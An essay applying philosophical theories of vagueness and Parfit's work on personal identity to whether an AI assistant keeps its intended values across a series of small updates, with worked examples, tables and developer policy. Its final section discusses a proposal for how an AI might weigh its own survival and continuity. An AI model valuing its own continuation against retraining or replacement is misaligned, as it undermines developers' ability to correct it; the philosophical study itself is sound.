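Williamson also considers cases in which usage favours neither side, such as when people are equally unwilling to call someone thin and to call them not thin. He suggests that a claim is then false by default, because a claim is false if it is not true. This rule is hard to apply to updates. If people are equally unwilling to say "the values are the same" and "the values have changed", it seems to make both claims false, but one of them should be true.

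The objection is more serious for new kinds of system. According to the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, people leave their criteria undeveloped where they have seen no need to decide. Its example is John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "Same person" could mean having the same body or the same memories, and ordinary life had never forced anyone to choose. People learned to talk about values mainly from one another, and an AI can separate things that usually go together in a person. In the STONIC tests, for instance, one model favoured different responses depending on whether it rated options, compared them or wrote its own. If an update changed only the written answers, past use of "same values" might not settle whether the model's values had stayed the same.

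However, MacFarlane (2019) argues in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that rival, non-classical theories of vagueness also commit their defenders to unknowable boundaries. For example, the strict-tolerant logic described earlier has a sharp boundary where the borderline cases begin. MacFarlane thinks that resisting epistemicism requires both an argument that vague words cannot have unknowable boundaries and a workable theory without them, and he tries to provide both.

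Williamson's reply shows that our failure to find a boundary is weak evidence against there being one, but not that the way we use "same values" has fixed a single boundary for AI systems. To support that claim, epistemicists have to rely on the general case for classical logic.

### If epistemicism is false

If there is no hidden boundary, a developer who approved update 16 did not make a mistake that only an all-knowing observer could detect. In that case, 0.1 is also not the chance of crossing a boundary, so the developer needs another reason to weight the loss by 0.1.

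Developers still need margins, because tests have error whichever theory of vagueness is correct. If a developer has promised to keep drift within 10 points and its tests are accurate to about 2.6 points, it should approve only versions with a measured drift of 7.4 points or less. Once the drift is clear, more test conversations still cannot settle a borderline case, whether the answer is unknowable or does not exist.

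Whether or not a hidden boundary exists, the developer must track the total drift since version 0, not only the latest change.

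## Could there be no single update at which the values were lost?

Supervaluationists agree with epistemicists that some update made the difference, but they deny that there is a hidden fact about which one it was. On their view, the way people use a vague term rules out some boundaries and leaves several others open. They count a claim as true only if it is true on every boundary left open.

Suppose an assistant goes through 20 updates, each of which makes its values slightly worse. Version 0 has the intended values and version 20 lacks them. Anyone who said that version 3 or version 18 was the first to lack them would have misunderstood what the developer intended, but any version from 9 to 14 is an acceptable choice. Version 5 has the intended values because it comes before all six acceptable choices, and version 16 lacks them because it comes after all six. Version 11 has them if the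 choice is 12, 13 or 14 and lacks them if the choice is 9, 10 or 11, so it is neither true nor false that version 11 has the intended values.

### Truth on every acceptable boundary

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) is the classic statement of the view. A way of making a vague term precise is admissible if it fits what the term already means. A vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. Fine compares a vague sentence to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it.

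| Version | Boundaries on which it has the intended values | "It has the intended values" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 6 of 6 | true |
| 9 | 5 of 6 | neither |
| 10 | 4 of 6 | neither |
| 11 | 3 of 6 | neither |
| 12 | 2 of 6 | neither |
| 13 | 1 of 6 | neither |
| 14 to 20 | 0 of 6 | false |

Fine objects to the seemingly simpler approach of adding "indefinite" as a third truth value and calculating the value of a long sentence from the values of its parts, because borderline claims can be logically connected. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "it is pink" and "it is red" are both indefinite, but "it is pink and red" is false. Similarly, "version 12 has the intended values and version 10 lacks them" is false on all six boundaries, although both halves are indefinite. "Version 12 has the intended values and so does version 11" also has two indefinite halves but is indefinite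 as a whole, so the values of the parts do not determine the value of the whole.

Fine also argues that four reasonable conditions lead only to this account of truth. The conditions are that ordinary logic applies once a language is completely precise, that one can always make a language completely precise, that making it more precise never overturns a truth, and that one could settle an indefinite sentence either way. By the last condition, a sentence that is true on every acceptable boundary cannot be indefinite, because no acceptable boundary would make it false.

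The account keeps the law of excluded middle, so "version 11 either has the intended values or lacks them" is true, even though neither half is true. Fine points out that the same holds for ambiguous sentences. If John went to the river bank, not a financial one, "John went to the bank" is true in one sense and false in the other, but "either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true in both.

### Why the tolerance principle seems true

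Each of the six boundaries makes a different version the first to fail. "Some version was the first to fail" is therefore true on all six, but "Version 11 was the first to fail" is true on only one, as is the same claim about any other candidate.

Each boundary has exactly one step from a version with the intended values to one without them. The general premise of the sorites argument rules out any such step, so it is false on all six boundaries and therefore simply false. Yet someone who checks its 20 instances one by one will find none that is false. Fourteen are true on every boundary. The other six, from "if version 8 has the intended values, so does version 9" to "if version 13 has them, so does version 14", each fail on only one boundary, which is not enough to make them false.

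Fine suggests two reasons why people accept the premise anyway. One is that any particular cut-off would seem arbitrary. But this isn't specific to vagueness, since the exact number of straws that breaks a camel's back would seem arbitrary too. The other is that the step at which the premise fails shifts from one boundary to the next. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, describes a further explanation, that people confuse the premise with a similar claim about what is definitely so. That claim is true and leads to no paradox. In the example, no version that definitely has the intended values comes immediately before one that definitely lacks them, because versions 9 to 13 lie between.

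Keefe recommends using a premise only if it is true however its vague terms are made precise. The tolerance premise fails this test. The reverse premise, that if version n + 1 has the intended values then so does version n, passes because the values only get worse. A reviewer who has correctly approved version 8 may therefore infer that version 7 was acceptable, but not that version 9 will be.

### Vague in several ways at once

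So far the example has only one source of vagueness, the position of the cut-off. "Same values" has at least one more, because a value profile covers several values and nothing fixes exactly how much each should count.

Suppose that each update lowers the assistant's honesty score by three points and its harm avoidance score by two. A developer takes a weighted average of the two losses and says that the values are no longer the same once that average reaches a limit. Any weight for honesty from a quarter to three quarters would be acceptable, as would any limit from 24 to 30 points. The table shows which version would fail first.

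| Weight on honesty | Limit of 24 points | Limit of 27 points | Limit of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 50% | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 25% | 11 | 12 | 14 |

The first failure again falls between versions 9 and 14. For example, it is version 13 if the limit is 29 points and honesty has a quarter of the weight. Agreeing on a limit would not remove the vagueness, because with a limit of 27 points, the first failure could still be at any version from 10 to 12.

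The weights can also leave open whether an update makes things better or worse. If the next update lowers honesty by four points and raises harm avoidance by four, the weighted total falls by two points when honesty has three quarters of the weight and rises by two when it has one quarter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that if two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, it may be impossible to say which is redder.

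### A true "some" with no true instance

Supervaluationists accept that it is true that some version was the first to fail. They deny that there is some version of which it is true that it was the first to fail, and only this second claim would describe a sharp boundary. They therefore have to reject the ordinary inference from the first claim to the second. According to the encyclopedia, this avoids the counterintuitive parts of epistemicism but conflicts with other intuitions.

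One defence is that vagueness lies only in language. This is plausible for AI values, because every version in the example has definite scores and the only open question is which scores count as having "the intended values". Keefe instead argues, in a 2000 book, that the oddity is worth accepting because the theory does better overall than its rivals.

Weatherson (2003), in *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”*, points out a difficulty with that comparison. Keefe criticises epistemicists for having no theory of how a word's use fixes a precise boundary, but supervaluationists have no real theory of how it fixes an imprecise one. In the example, supervaluationists would have to explain why the acceptable boundaries run from 9 to 14 rather than 8 to 15.

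### Rules of inference that fail

A more technical objection concerns conditional proof, the rule that if B follows from A, we may conclude "if A, then B". Fine noticed that this rule fails once a language includes the word "definitely", in the sense of "on every acceptable boundary".

For a supervaluationist, "version 11 has the intended values" is true only if it is true on every boundary, so it entails that version 11 definitely has them. But the conditional "if version 11 has the intended values, then it definitely has them" is not true, because on the boundary that puts the first failure at version 12, version 11 has the intended values but does not definitely have them.

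Argument by cases fails too. Version 11, a borderline case, either has the intended values or lacks them. If it has them, it follows that it definitely has them, and if it lacks them, it follows that it definitely lacks them. Ordinary logic would then let us conclude that version 11 is not a borderline case.

Keefe's remedy is to weaken the rules so that, if B follows from A, we may conclude only "if definitely A, then B". Weatherson objects that the weakened rules cannot prove even "if p, then p".

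Supervaluationists could reply that few ordinary arguments contain "definitely". But Williamson (2018), in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*, builds on a discovery by Delia Graff Fara that the rules fail even without it. Consider this argument:

- Version n has the intended values.
- Version m lacks them.
- Therefore, versions n and m are more than one update apart.

If version n has the intended values and version m lacks them, then m does not come one update after n. By supervaluationist standards this is a good argument in the 20-update example, because if both premises are true, n is at most 8 and m is at least 14. Ordinary logic lets us turn it around to conclude that if version n has the intended values and version m comes one update later, then version m does not lack them. That is the sorites step again, and supervaluationists must reject it, since version 8 has the intended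 values and it is indeterminate whether version 9 does. Williamson thinks people avoid the paradox by never accepting the first argument, rather than by accepting it and then refusing to turn it around, as supervaluationists hold.

His treatment of the mathematical symbol for "approximately equal" applies directly to "close enough". Suppose that two versions are close enough if their scores differ by less than some tolerance, and that any tolerance from 2 to 5 points is acceptable. Two versions are then definitely close enough if they differ by less than 2 points, and definitely too far apart if they differ by 5 or more. If A is definitely close enough to B, and B to C, then A and C differ by less than 4 points, so they are not definitely too far apart. No three versions can therefore be a definite counterexample to transitivity, even though the relation is not transitive. A series in which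 each version is definitely close enough to the next needs at least four versions to end definitely too far from where it began. When the tolerance is vague, a developer who looks at only a few versions at a time can therefore miss the problem.

These arguments count more against equating truth with truth on every acceptable boundary than against the idea that there are several such boundaries. Some supervaluationists no longer equate the two, but Williamson replies that their view is then very hard to distinguish from epistemicism. Fine no longer holds the view he set out in 1975.

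### Which boundaries are acceptable?

The range from version 9 to version 14 also has sharp boundaries. Version 8 is the last version that definitely has the intended values, so the small update to version 9 still seems to make a difference.

Supervaluationists reply that "acceptable" is vague too. Perhaps one could reasonably say that the acceptable boundaries run from 8 to 15, from 9 to 14 or from 10 to 13. Version 9 is a borderline case on the first two ranges but definitely has the intended values on the third, so it is indeterminate whether it is a borderline case. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Each of versions 5, 11 and 16 has the same status on all three ranges.

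But this list of three ranges is also precise, so the same objection applies to it. Fine describes a hierarchy in which one chooses a boundary, then a set of acceptable boundaries, then a set of such sets, and so on. He finds no natural place to stop, though our intuitions seem to fail after the second or third level. Weatherson doubts that the vagueness of "acceptable" helps. Every way of making that word precise yields exactly one set of acceptable boundaries, so by supervaluationist standards it is true that there is exactly one such set.

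Supervaluationists may therefore have moved the sharp boundary rather than removed it. This matters less to a developer than to a logician, because a developer can treat any version that might be borderline as borderline, and only a version or two at each end of the range will stop counting as a clear case.

### Degrees of truth

Supervaluationists put versions 9 and 13 in the same category, although version 9 has the intended values on five of the six boundaries and version 13 on only one. Dorothy Edgington's theory distinguishes them by giving each claim a *verity*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close the claim is to being clearly true. She holds that verities obey the laws of probability. If the six boundaries have equal weight, "version 9 has the intended values" has a verity of 5/6 and "version 13 has the intended values" has a verity of 1/6.

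Here, "if version 8 has the intended values, so does version 9" means that it is not the case that version 8 has them and version 9 lacks them. This is false on one of the six boundaries, so its verity is 5/6. Each of the next five steps, up to the one from version 13 to version 14, also has a verity of 5/6, while the other 14 steps have a verity of 1. In a valid argument, the conclusion's verity can fall short of 1 by no more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. The six shortfalls of 1/6 add up to 1, so the conclusion that version 20 has the intended values can have a verity of 0, as it does. Short chains are safer. For example, the claim that version 10 has the intended values, two steps on from version 8, still has a verity of 4/6.

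Edgington compares this with the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Slight doubts about many sentences add up to a serious doubt that all of them are true.

The equal weights are an assumption. In the table of weights and limits, three of the nine combinations put the first failure at version 11 and only one puts it at version 9. But the shortfalls add up to 1 with any weights, because exactly one step fails on each boundary, so the solution to the long form of the paradox does not depend on the exact degrees.

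Whether every step is nearly true depends on how we read "if". Edgington also defines the verity of B given A, which is the value B would have if we decided to count A as true. On this reading, the six steps in the example have values of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so not all of them are nearly true. The last is 0 because version 13 has the intended values only if version 14 is the first to fail.

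Keefe's main objection is that near-truth cannot explain why people find the general tolerance premise in the short form compelling. That premise is false wherever the boundary is drawn, so its verity is 0. Edgington treats the separate steps as more basic, but Keefe thinks people believe each step because they already accept the general principle that such small differences don't matter.

Other degree theories give a general claim the value of its least true instance. The tolerance premise would then be 5/6 true, which explains its appeal, but a single nearly true premise would lead from a true starting point to a wholly false conclusion. Many of these theories also give "A and B" the value of its less true part. That makes "version 12 has the intended values and version 10 lacks them" a third true, although no acceptable boundary makes it true.

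Another worry is false precision. If there is no fact about whether version 11 has the intended values, it is hard to see why there should be a fact that it has them to degree 0.5. Decock and Douven (2017) try to explain verities by deriving them from how our concepts relate to one another. *Verities and truth-values* disputes Edgington's suggestion that her theory and classical semantics are compatible descriptions of the same thing.

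A developer could use verities where an epistemicist would use probabilities of crossing a hidden boundary. The developer could then count a sixth of the full loss at each of the six steps. But this would be a policy for spreading caution over the zone, and no later discovery could show that the first failure had been at version 12.

### Theories of vagueness in AI policy

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that debates about AI safety suffer from vagueness about what it means for a system to be safe. They match three approaches to these debates with three views of vagueness.

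| View of vagueness | Approach to values | Preferred kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is a right choice, but we are uncertain what it is | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Incomparability: no definition is objectively better than its rivals | Values are plural and have no common measure | Refusing an unsuitable system |
| Semantic indeterminacy: a word's boundary depends on a community's agreement | Concepts are fuzzy | Checking that outcomes are equitable, for example by measuring bias |

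Epistemicism is a poor match for the approach of having machines learn human preferences. Researchers who take that approach assume that the missing information can be found, and Dobbe and colleagues say that, for epistemicists, more information may help reveal a boundary. But leading epistemicists such as Williamson hold that nobody can find the boundary of a vague term. Someone can also believe in sharp boundaries without believing that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

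Semantic indeterminacy, as Dobbe and colleagues describe it, also differs from supervaluationism. In their illustration, two communities, Persians and Romans, confidently draw the line for "heap" in different places. In the 20-update example, a single developer's understanding of its own intentions leaves open six possible boundaries. The paper also treats competing definitions of fairness as semantic indeterminacy, but these are more like competing weights for honesty and harm avoidance.

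Incomparability fits the problem of weights better. Dobbe and colleagues draw on Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning comparable in importance although neither is better and they are not equal. Two versions of an assistant, one more honest and the other more careful, could be on a par. Chang was writing about one person's choices, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and amounts of power, which makes the choice of weights political.

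Their main conclusion is that formal methods alone cannot resolve vagueness, and that developers need to deliberate with the people a system affects. Supervaluationists can support this by arguing that if everything about how people use a phrase is compatible with six boundaries, no calculation from those facts will select one. Calculation can still show that versions 5 and 16 lie outside the disputed range and so need no deliberation.

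### Deciding in the middle zone

If supervaluationists are right, the developer has to decide whether to count versions 9 to 13 as having kept the original values. Once it knows version 11's scores, more testing won't help, because there is no further fact to discover about whether that version kept them.

On Keefe's account of stipulation, treating a borderline claim as true means setting aside every possible boundary that would make it false. If the developer counts version 11 as having the intended values, it rules out a first failure at version 9, 10 or 11, so it must also accept versions 9 and 10. Version 12 remains open. If the developer then accepts version 12, and later 13, the only possible boundary left is at 14.

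Each of these decisions is permissible when the developer makes it. But a developer who decides only when each new version arrives, and always in that version's favour, will end up with the most permissive boundary without ever having chosen it. The developer can avoid this by fixing the boundary before reaching version 9.

Indeterminacy also limits what an investigation can find afterwards. At version 16, the developer can truthfully say that the intended values are gone, but not that any one update removed them. It can still go back to version 8, the last version with the intended values on all six boundaries, or to a slightly earlier one, since the edge of the indeterminate zone is itself vague.

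## Is an unbroken chain of small changes enough, or must the latest version resemble the first?

In the 20-update example, version 20 clearly lacks version 0's values, whatever is true of the versions in between. A developer might still say that the values have developed, as a person's do, rather than disappeared. People change enormously between childhood and old age, yet an old woman is the same person as the girl she used to be. If an unbroken chain of small changes can preserve a person's identity, perhaps it can also preserve an AI's values.

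Personal identity, however, has its own version of the problem. *Intransitivity and criteria of personal identity* (2010), a Pomona College course handout, reprints a story that the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published in 1785. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. He becomes an army officer, captures an enemy standard in his first campaign, and late in life becomes a general. When he captures the standard, he remembers the flogging. As a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

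Reid used the story to argue against a view usually credited to John Locke, that you are the same person as someone in the past if you remember that person's experiences. By this test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Identity is transitive, so the general must also be the boy, and the view contradicts itself.

The natural repair is to let a chain of overlapping memories connect a person to his earlier self. The general then counts as the same person as the boy because he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy.

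### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, builds this repair into a general theory with two relations:

- *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of direct connections between a person at one time and a person at another. Examples are a memory of an earlier experience, an intention that the person later carries out, and a belief, desire or character trait that lasts.
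- *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Connectedness comes in degrees, since there may be thousands of direct connections or only one. Connectedness is strong if there are enough direct connections. Parfit thinks nobody can define "enough" precisely, but he says there are enough if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

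Strong connectedness cannot be the criterion of personal identity, because it is not transitive. You are strongly connected to yourself yesterday, who was strongly connected to yourself the day before, and so on, but you are not strongly connected to yourself twenty years ago. Continuity does reach back that far, because it is the transitive closure of strong connectedness, restricted to chains that run in one direction in time. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, compares continuity to being someone's relative and connectedness to being a *close* relative. Birds are your relatives through common descent, and in this sense they are as much your relatives as your children are.

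We can have a criterion of identity without knowing what is worth caring about. At one point in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit ranks connectedness above continuity, and later he assumes that neither matters more, but he consistently rejects the view that only continuity matters. Suppose that in two days you will remember only what you experience tomorrow. Your memory would still be continuous, because each day would link to the next, but most people would deeply regret the loss. Parfit says the same of someone who gradually stops loving everyone they now love, or who loses the traits they most value in themselves.

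### One hundred dispositions

We can apply the distinction to values by counting the dispositions that two versions share. Suppose version 0 has 100 value dispositions, such as admitting uncertainty or refusing to help with fraud, and each update replaces five with new ones. Neighbouring versions always share 95. If each update replaces only dispositions that remain from version 0, version 10 shares 50 with version 0, version 11 shares 45, and version 20 shares none.

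If we borrow Parfit's threshold, two versions are strongly connected when they share at least 50 dispositions. Version 0 is strongly connected to version 10 but not to version 11. Continuity still holds from version 0 to version 20, because each version shares far more than 50 dispositions with the next.

Real updates would not replace the dispositions in such a neat order. Suppose instead that each update replaces five of the 100 at random, and that replaced dispositions never return. Each original disposition then has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each update, so the average number of originals left after n updates is 100 × 0.95ⁿ.

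| Updates | Original dispositions left, never replacing the same one twice | Average left, replacing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 14 | 30 | 49 |
| 20 | 0 | 36 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 |

Random replacement slows the loss of the original dispositions because later updates increasingly replace dispositions that earlier updates introduced. Even so, on average, fewer than half of the originals remain after 14 updates.

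Version 20 would still share some abilities with version 0, such as writing English. Parfit makes a similar point with imaginary people who reproduce by splitting in two. Quinquagesima, the fiftieth person in a line of descent from Eve, inherits general abilities such as speaking and swimming, but none of the psychological features that distinguish Eve from the others. Similarly, a developer should not treat shared skills as evidence of shared values.

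### The empty question

Parfit also used sorites series to argue about identity. In his Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon flips switches in Parfit's brain, each replacing a few of his memories and traits with Napoleon's. Parfit would clearly survive a few switches, but flipping all of them would produce a person wholly like Napoleon. It is hard to believe that a single switch could determine whether he survives, which suggests that he would survive in every case.

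A second series, the Physical Spectrum, replaces 1 per cent of his cells with exact duplicates, then 50 per cent, then 99 per cent, and finally all of them. The same reasoning suggests that he would survive this too.

The Combined Spectrum rules out that answer. Here the new cells make the person less like Parfit and more like Greta Garbo, in both body and mind, instead of duplicating the old cells. At the far end, scientists destroy his body and build a replica of Garbo at 30, who is clearly not Parfit. So either there is a sharp line somewhere in the series, which nobody could find, or in some of the middle cases the question "Would that person be me?" has no answer.

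Parfit accepts the second option. He calls the question empty because someone who knew exactly which cells and psychological connections remained would know everything about the outcome. "It is me" and "it is someone else who is partly like me" would be two descriptions of the same outcome.

Epistemicists believe that even "heap" has a sharp boundary nobody can find, so the fact that nobody could find this line would not persuade them. Parfit has a better argument, which is to ask what the line could consist in if a person is not something separate from a brain, a body and a series of experiences. An epistemicist can answer that the meaning of "same person" fixes the line. But someone awaiting surgery is hardly afraid of crossing a line fixed by the meaning of a phrase.

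It is hard to believe that "Am I about to die?" could be an empty question, but much easier to believe this of "Does version 11 still have the same values?" A developer who knows which 45 of the 100 dispositions version 11 has kept has nothing further to find out.

The cases in these spectra are alternatives, each a single operation on the same original person, whereas updates follow one another. This makes a large difference to continuity. The surgeon would produce exactly the same Napoleon-like person by flipping all the switches at once or one a day. If the surgeon flipped them all at once, no chain would lead from Parfit to that person. If the surgeon flipped one a day, each day's person would be strongly connected to the next day's, so Parfit and the final person would be continuous, provided that surgery is an acceptable cause.

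A developer could get around a continuity requirement by splitting a large update in two. Replacing all 100 dispositions at once breaks continuity, but replacing 50 in one update and the other 50 in the next does not. The final system is the same either way, so continuity cannot be what makes its values acceptable.

### Lookalikes and backups

Connectedness and continuity can come apart, and a system can also resemble version 0 without standing in either relation to it.

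| System compared with version 0 | Dispositions in common | Chain from version 0? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 90 | yes | connected and continuous |
| Version 20, with no disposition replaced twice | 0 | yes | continuous but not connected |
| A lookalike that another company trained independently | 100 | no | similar only |
| An unrelated system with different values | 0 | no | neither |

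The lookalike has all of version 0's dispositions, but it would have had them even if version 0 had never existed. It therefore lacks connectedness, which requires that the later system have its values *because* the earlier one had them.

Suppose the developer withdraws version 20 and restores a backup of version 0. The backup has all 100 of version 0's dispositions, so it is both connected to version 0 and continuous with it, by a chain of one link. But it shares no dispositions with version 20, and the only path between them goes back to version 0 and then forward again. Parfit does not count such a path as continuity, so version 20 and the backup are more like separate descendants of version 0 than stages of one life.

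The backup differs from the lookalike because it has the right kind of cause. An example from Parfit shows why the cause matters. Just before a climber falls and is knocked unconscious, his companion shouts something, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. The apparent memory is accurate, but it comes from the conversation rather than the experience, so it is not a real memory.

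Parfit distinguishes three versions of the requirement. The narrow version demands the normal cause, which for human memories includes the survival of the brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause at all. Copying a file is a reliable cause, so the backup satisfies the wide version. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, asks whether the widest version still requires the later feature to depend on the earlier one. He reports Jeff McMahan's recollection that Parfit, when asked, favoured saying it does not. On that reading, even the lookalike would be connected to version 0.

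Models that learn from another model's answers fall between the backup and the lookalike. A developer might train a new system to imitate version 0, or a competitor's system might pick up some of version 0's values from conversations that users posted online. The values depend on version 0 in both cases, but the second connection seems too accidental to make the competitor's system a continuation of version 0.

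### Lewis's reply to Parfit

Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. His main argument relies on a case in which surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both resulting people would be continuous with the original person. He cannot be identical to both, since they are two people, but his relation to each seems about as good as ordinary survival.

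According to NYU's *Lewis* (2001), a course handout, the philosopher David Lewis tried to keep both the idea that mental continuity and connectedness are what matters and the idea that identity is. In his view, a person is made up of stages, and stages that are related in the right way belong to the same person. If someone is going to divide, he thought, there are two people all along, and they share their early stages.

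In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit replies that this does not make the two relations coincide. Before the division, the present stage of one person, Left, is continuous with the future stages of the other, Right, as well as with his own. If continuity is what matters in Left's survival, then someone else's future also contains what matters in Left's survival.

People split into two only in thought experiments, but AI systems do so routinely. For example, a company can fine-tune copies of one model separately for a hospital and a bank. The company gains little by asking which version is really the original, but it can measure how many of the original model's dispositions each version has kept.

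Lewis also gave connectedness a larger role than the standard view does. On that view, as *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains, a future person can be you without any direct psychological connection to you. Lewis accepted that if a human body lived longer than connectedness lasts, it would eventually belong to a different person.

To apply this to the 100 dispositions, suppose versions belong to the same AI only if every two of them share at least 50 dispositions. Suppose also that no disposition is replaced more than once. Versions 0 to 10 then make up one AI, versions 1 to 11 another, and so on up to versions 10 to 20, which gives eleven overlapping AIs. Version 10 belongs to all of them. This account reflects that versions 0 and 20 share no dispositions, without singling out one update as the moment of replacement. But it is a strange way to count,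 and it doesn't give a single answer about which AI a customer is using.

Parfit prefers to speak of successive selves within one life, much as historians divide a nation's history into periods. Because connectedness comes in degrees, he lets the speaker choose where one self ends and the next begins.

### Gustafsson's objections

Parfit calls what matters Relation R and defines it as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity" with the right kind of cause. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, points out that this relation is not transitive. Suppose two updates each replace 60 of an AI's 100 dispositions, and the second removes all 40 that survived the first. Version 1 shares 40 dispositions with version 0 and 40 with version 2, so it is connected to each, but not strongly. Versions 0 and 2 share no dispositions, and no chain of strong connections links them. Relation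 R therefore holds between each version and the next, but not between versions 0 and 2.

Gustafsson also questions the "at least half" threshold. Identity is all-or-nothing, so a criterion of identity may need a cut-off somewhere. But what matters in survival should come in degrees, and nothing seems special about half.

His main objection is that the chains give results that are hard to accept, whether they must run one way in time or can run backwards and then forwards. In a variant of Reid's story, the old general remembers being flogged as a boy but nothing of his time as an officer. If only memories count and chains must run one way, the officer is not continuous with the general and has no special reason to care what happens to him, although this looks like ordinary survival with some forgetting. If chains can run backwards and then forwards, the boy links the officer to the general.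 But then the two people who result from a division are also continuous with each other, and each should care about the other's future as if it were his own.

One solution is to count lasting beliefs and desires as well as memories, since the officer and the general probably share many of them. Gustafsson replies that such links can be trivial. After one person divides into two, one of them might publish a philosophical paper that converts the other to his most fundamental beliefs. The second person's beliefs would then depend on the first's, but this should not give the first a special stake in the second's future. He argues that we can exclude such links only by requiring a continuing brain, which would make the account no longer purely psychological.

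Both sides of the dilemma arise with AI systems. Restoring a backup resembles the case of the general who remembers only his boyhood, and fine-tuning one model for two customers resembles the case of one person dividing into two. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single relation to determine whose future an AI should care about. A developer can avoid it by recording which version came from which and separately measuring the values they share.

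### What developers and users need

A developer that wants to keep the intended values needs the latest version to have them, and an unbroken chain of small changes does not ensure that. The developer does not need a causal connection between versions for its own sake, since an independently trained model with exactly the same dispositions would serve customers just as well.

The cause of a resemblance is still useful evidence of whether it will hold in untested situations. A lookalike that matches version 0 in 1,000 test conversations may differ from it in the next one, but an exact backup running with the same settings should keep matching it, because it is the same system.

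Counting the dispositions that the first and latest versions share is not enough, because some dispositions are worth losing. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, as well as all memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the resulting person but might welcome the change. He therefore judges such cases by both the degree of connectedness and the value of the resulting person's features. Similarly, an assistant improves when it loses its disposition to flatter people. If it starts helping people to build biological weapons, it becomes unacceptable even if it keeps all its other dispositions.

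Users who rely on familiar behaviour need connectedness in the traits they notice and depend on. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) distinguishes what a system technically preserves, what evidence of this reaches the user, and whether the user then judges the system to be the same. Keeping an account and its chat history may not be enough if the traits by which the user recognised the assistant have gone. These users also need connectedness to the version they got used to, which may not be version 0.

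Gradual change has some value because someone who uses an assistant every day can adjust to 20 small updates more easily than to one large one, but someone who returns after 20 updates doesn't get this benefit. The daily user may also adjust so smoothly that they never notice the assistant becoming less candid.

A familiar character can also continue while the system behind it changes. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character may remain psychologically continuous when different running copies of the same model produce it. The paper acknowledges that the case is harder when a service sends some of the user's questions to a larger or smaller model. An update in the middle of a long conversation is similar, since the new version receives the transcript but may have different dispositions.

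### Is continuity worth something in itself?

Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, defends continuity by separating two meanings of "what matters". We can badly want a change not to happen without thinking it would weaken our concern for the person who undergoes it. Many people dread Alzheimer's disease, which destroys memories and plans but leaves continuity intact until its late stages. Yet Steuwer thinks that if you learned you would be tortured after developing it, you would be right to feel the same horror as if you were going to be tortured in good health. Similarly, parents want their children to be happy and successful, but they do not stop loving a child who is neither.

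He adds that maximum connectedness is not even desirable, because nobody wants a life without growth. If continuity is the basis of our concern for ourselves, people can change a great deal and still have as much reason to care about their future.

Parfit would reply that a person can rationally give a relation less weight where it is weaker, as connectedness to the distant future usually is. He accepts that all of your future is equally yours, but regards this as a superficial truth. Birds are in the same sense as much your relatives as your children are, but no one concludes that they should inherit an equal share of your money.

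The horror in the torture example also may not come from psychological continuity. Steuwer notes that McMahan and others think it rational to be concerned about a future self in the last stages of Alzheimer's, when no psychological continuity is left. If they are right, the horror must have another source, such as the survival of the same brain.

Steuwer's argument is about whose welfare to care about. Even if he is right, it gives a developer no reason to believe that version 20 has version 0's values. Similarly, parents may still love a son who has become dishonest, but their love is no reason to trust him with their savings.

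Steuwer's argument against degrees of continuity is more useful to a developer. Steuwer finds it implausible to grade a chain's continuity by its most abrupt change. By that measure, St Paul, who changed suddenly on the road to Damascus, had a less continuous life than someone who drifted through many unrelated ways of living in smaller steps. Steuwer objects that Paul's life has a clear story with only one interruption.

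Judging a series of updates by its largest single change leads to the same mistake. Twenty updates that each replace five dispositions, until all 100 have been replaced, would score better than one update that replaces ten and leaves the other 90 in place permanently.

### An AI's interest in its own survival

It is controversial whether AI systems have interests at all. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes what an AI would have reason to care about if it did. His answer uses connectedness instead of an all-or-nothing idea of identity. An AI with identity pattern u should value an outcome by adding up the wellbeing w of every being i, weighted by that being's connectedness c to the pattern:

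S(u) = Σ c(u, i) × w(i)

The pattern includes memories, character, relationships and skills. The AI is an egoist if the weight c is 1 for the running system and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian if c is 1 for every being with feelings. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between.

He measures connectedness by shared information and gives less credit for information that many systems have. In the simplest case, the pattern consists of independent pieces, and he divides the credit for each piece equally among the active systems that have it. Suppose the pattern has 100 equally informative pieces and a successor keeps 40 of them. Ten of these are in no other active system, and the other 30 are also in nine other active systems. The successor gets full credit for the ten and a tenth of the credit for each of the 30, so its connectedness is (10 + 3)/100, or 0.13.

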